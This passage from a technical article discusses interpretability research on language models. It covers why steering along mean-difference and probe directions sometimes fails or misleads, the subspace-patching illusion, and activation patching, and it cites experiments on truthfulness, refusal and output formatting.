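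A simple calculation accounts for much of this pattern. If the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δ, a direction's relative effect is its cosine with Δ times the relative distance it can be pushed within the side-effect budget. Directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ and could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as far. For truthfulness in Qwen at λ = τ, the predicted relative effect is 33% and the measured one is 25%. Across the whole family, correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

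The prediction was too low for Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that neither separates the classes nor steers the model, but lowers the mean difference's cosine with every other direction. Such a component would also explain why the mean difference changed the answers despite an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness. It resembles the dominant coordinate that Martorell and Bianchi found in Gemma 3.

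Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers, and the steering optimum lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. They computed every direction from a closed formula, so these results don't cover trained logistic probes. They also equalised side effects only for the next token of neutral sentences, so two pushes with the same K may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

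In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker compared steering along a mean difference with steering along a random direction. They asked models 4,000 factual questions and let them reply "I don't know". The mean difference was in activations between questions that a model couldn't answer correctly in six attempts and questions that it could. Among wrong answers that the model seldom repeated, steering along it raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same K raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Among wrong answers that the model repeated consistently, the mean difference raised it by only 2 to 5 points.

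### A mean difference that steers the wrong way

The mean difference can also detect a concept perfectly but fail to steer the model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1. But adding the vector from real to invented made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

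The labels describe the questions, while the outcome is whether the model refuses. Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things, so moving an activation towards "invented" need not move it towards refusal. Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the model's output weights, which turn the final activation into a score for each possible token. They averaged the weights for words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". Activations for invented things scored lower on this direction than those for real ones, and its cosine with the mean difference was −0.06. Adding the mean difference therefore lowers the refusal score. This doesn't contradict Belrose's theorem, which guarantees a rise only in linear scores that help to predict the labels. To steer refusals, it would be better to contrast questions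 the model refused with questions it answered.

Galeone and colleagues emphasize another cosine more. They built a second detection direction by subtracting the output weights for confident opening words from those for cautious ones. Its cosine with the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and they treat this consistency as a signature of the gap between detecting and acting. The choice of words could explain much of this result. Both directions add the weights for "I" and subtract those for "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the weight vectors for all the listed words were equally long and perpendicular to each other, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

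Galeone and colleagues also tried rotating this second detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On 30 questions about plausible but invented facts, the refusal rate rose from 13% without steering to 60% with the rotated direction. They report no result for the unrotated direction on those questions. In an earlier test on 20 easier questions, the refusal rate was between 80% and 90% at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so there is little evidence that the rotation helped.

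### Why some mean differences steer unreliably

Mean-difference steering can work on average and still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 data sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations that showed the behaviour and activations that didn't.

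Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If n differences of length 1 have an average cosine of c with each other, their average cosine with the mean difference is

√(c + (1 − c)/n)

For large n, this is 0.77 when c is 0.6 and 0.32 when c is 0.1. Agreement can be low because individual differences are noisy, in which case more examples give a better average. It can also be low because the behaviour moves activations in different directions for different questions, in which case no single vector works for all of them. Braun favours the second explanation and concludes that steering fails when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

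Across Braun's data sets, steering was also more reliable where the mean difference separated the classes better, but this doesn't hold in every experiment. In Gemma 3, the mean difference for truthfulness steered the model even though it barely separated the classes. The mean difference for invented things in Gemma 2 separated the classes perfectly but steered the model the wrong way. In Braun's data sets, at least, the labels describe the same behaviour that steering is meant to change.

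### From a changed output to a location

If pushing activations along an estimated truth direction changes a model's answers, that doesn't establish that the model represents truth along that direction, because pushing along other directions may change the answers too. When Braun wrote the training prompts in seven ways, the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps fitted on neutral text to map the sentiment mean differences of LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma's activation space. The mapped vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect.

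A model may use a concept even if changing activations along the concept's direction has little effect, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. In LLaMA, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.96 at layer 14 and 0.94 at layer 28. But changing activations along the mean difference had a much smaller effect on the answers at layer 28 (0.011, down from 0.333), even though larger side effects were allowed there. Most of the computation that depends on truth may already have happened by that layer.

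Steering may also seem to fail because the strength is wrong. Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B to stop wrapping its JSON output in code-formatting marks. Steering had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and worked on every query above 3.5, so an experiment that stopped at 2 would have found no effect. In their experiments on invented things, the useful strength was 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a LLaMA model.

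A push can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers replace one input's score along a direction v with another's. Replacing the score of input B with that of input A gives

x_B′ = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. Later layers do not use the first coordinate. They would answer TRUE if the second coordinate rose, but it is zero for both statements. Replacing either coordinate of the false statement's activation with its value from the true statement therefore has no effect on the answer. But changing the false statement's score along v = (1, 1)/√2 to match the true statement's moves (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers TRUE. The score along v differs between true and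 false statements because of the first coordinate, while the edit changes the answer through the second, which carries no information about truth in ordinary use.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of a model that had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. An MLP layer expands each activation into a longer list of hidden numbers and then compresses the result. Many directions among the hidden numbers don't affect the layer's output, so they can serve as the ignored coordinate. The researchers searched for the direction with the strongest effect on the answer and found one that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

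One objection is that the model might use two representations whose effects normally cancel. In the example, replacing everything except the score along v turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which pushes the answer equally far in the opposite direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible in general, because their results would then imply that nearly every MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate a feature contains such a cancelling pair.

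Their search selected directions by their effect on the output, which neither a mean difference nor a probe does. With enough data, the mean difference has no component along a coordinate whose average is the same in both classes, so in this example it is (2, 0) and steering along it does nothing. A probe can still carry some of the same risk, because the Fisher direction can put weight on such a coordinate to cancel noise. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the Fisher direction is (1, −0.8), so steering along it lowers the second coordinate, which has the same average for true and false statements. This affects any later computation that uses that coordinate.

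The mean difference, Δ, can mislead in other ways. If the true statements are about sport more often than the false ones, adding Δ also moves activations towards sport. Adding several times Δ can move them well outside the range that ordinary text produces.

### Swapping activations between ordinary inputs

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from one input and inserts it at the same layer and token while the model runs on another input. This requires no choice of direction or strength. Marks and Tegmark used this method before they estimated any truth direction. One of their prompts ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto". They copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the model's run on the Chicago prompt, one layer and one token at a time.

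In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, three groups of activations affected the answer when swapped between prompts. One probably carries the identity of the city, and another already contains the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from the third group, which lies over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it. Because the inserted activation came from an ordinary sentence, its effect is good evidence that something at that layer and token matters for the answer. The swap doesn't isolate truth, because it also transfers everything else that differs between the prompts, such as how strongly the model associates the city with the country.

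Galeone and colleagues used the same kind of test for output formatting. They copied activations at layers 20 to 25 from a run that produced clean JSON into one that would have added code-formatting marks. The marks disappeared in all ten cases. This supports the claim that those layers control the format, and the test doesn't rely on any estimated direction.

Researchers can test a direction by swapping only the score along it and comparing the result with a swap of the full activation. In the illusion example, the full swap turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, while the swap along v produces (0, 1) and changes the answer. An effect that appears when swapping along one direction but not in the full swap is therefore a warning sign. Using scores from ordinary inputs doesn't prevent the problem, because neither input produces the activation (0, 1).

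Makelov and colleagues think such swaps are less likely to produce this illusion in the residual stream than in an MLP layer's hidden activations. In the name task, they also found a direction for the names' positions where earlier work had already traced that information. They measured its effect on the answer and checked its role with further experiments on the model's internal steps.

A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret for a probe than for a mean difference. Swapping probe scores between the average true and false statements moves the activation only by the projection of the mean difference Δ onto the probe direction, the same small shift as in Marks and Tegmark's scaling. When the cosine between the probe and Δ is 0.25, the lowest that Sadeghi and Becker found at the probe end of their family of directions, the swap covers about 6% of the distance along Δ. The model's answer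 may then stay the same even if the model depends on the concept.
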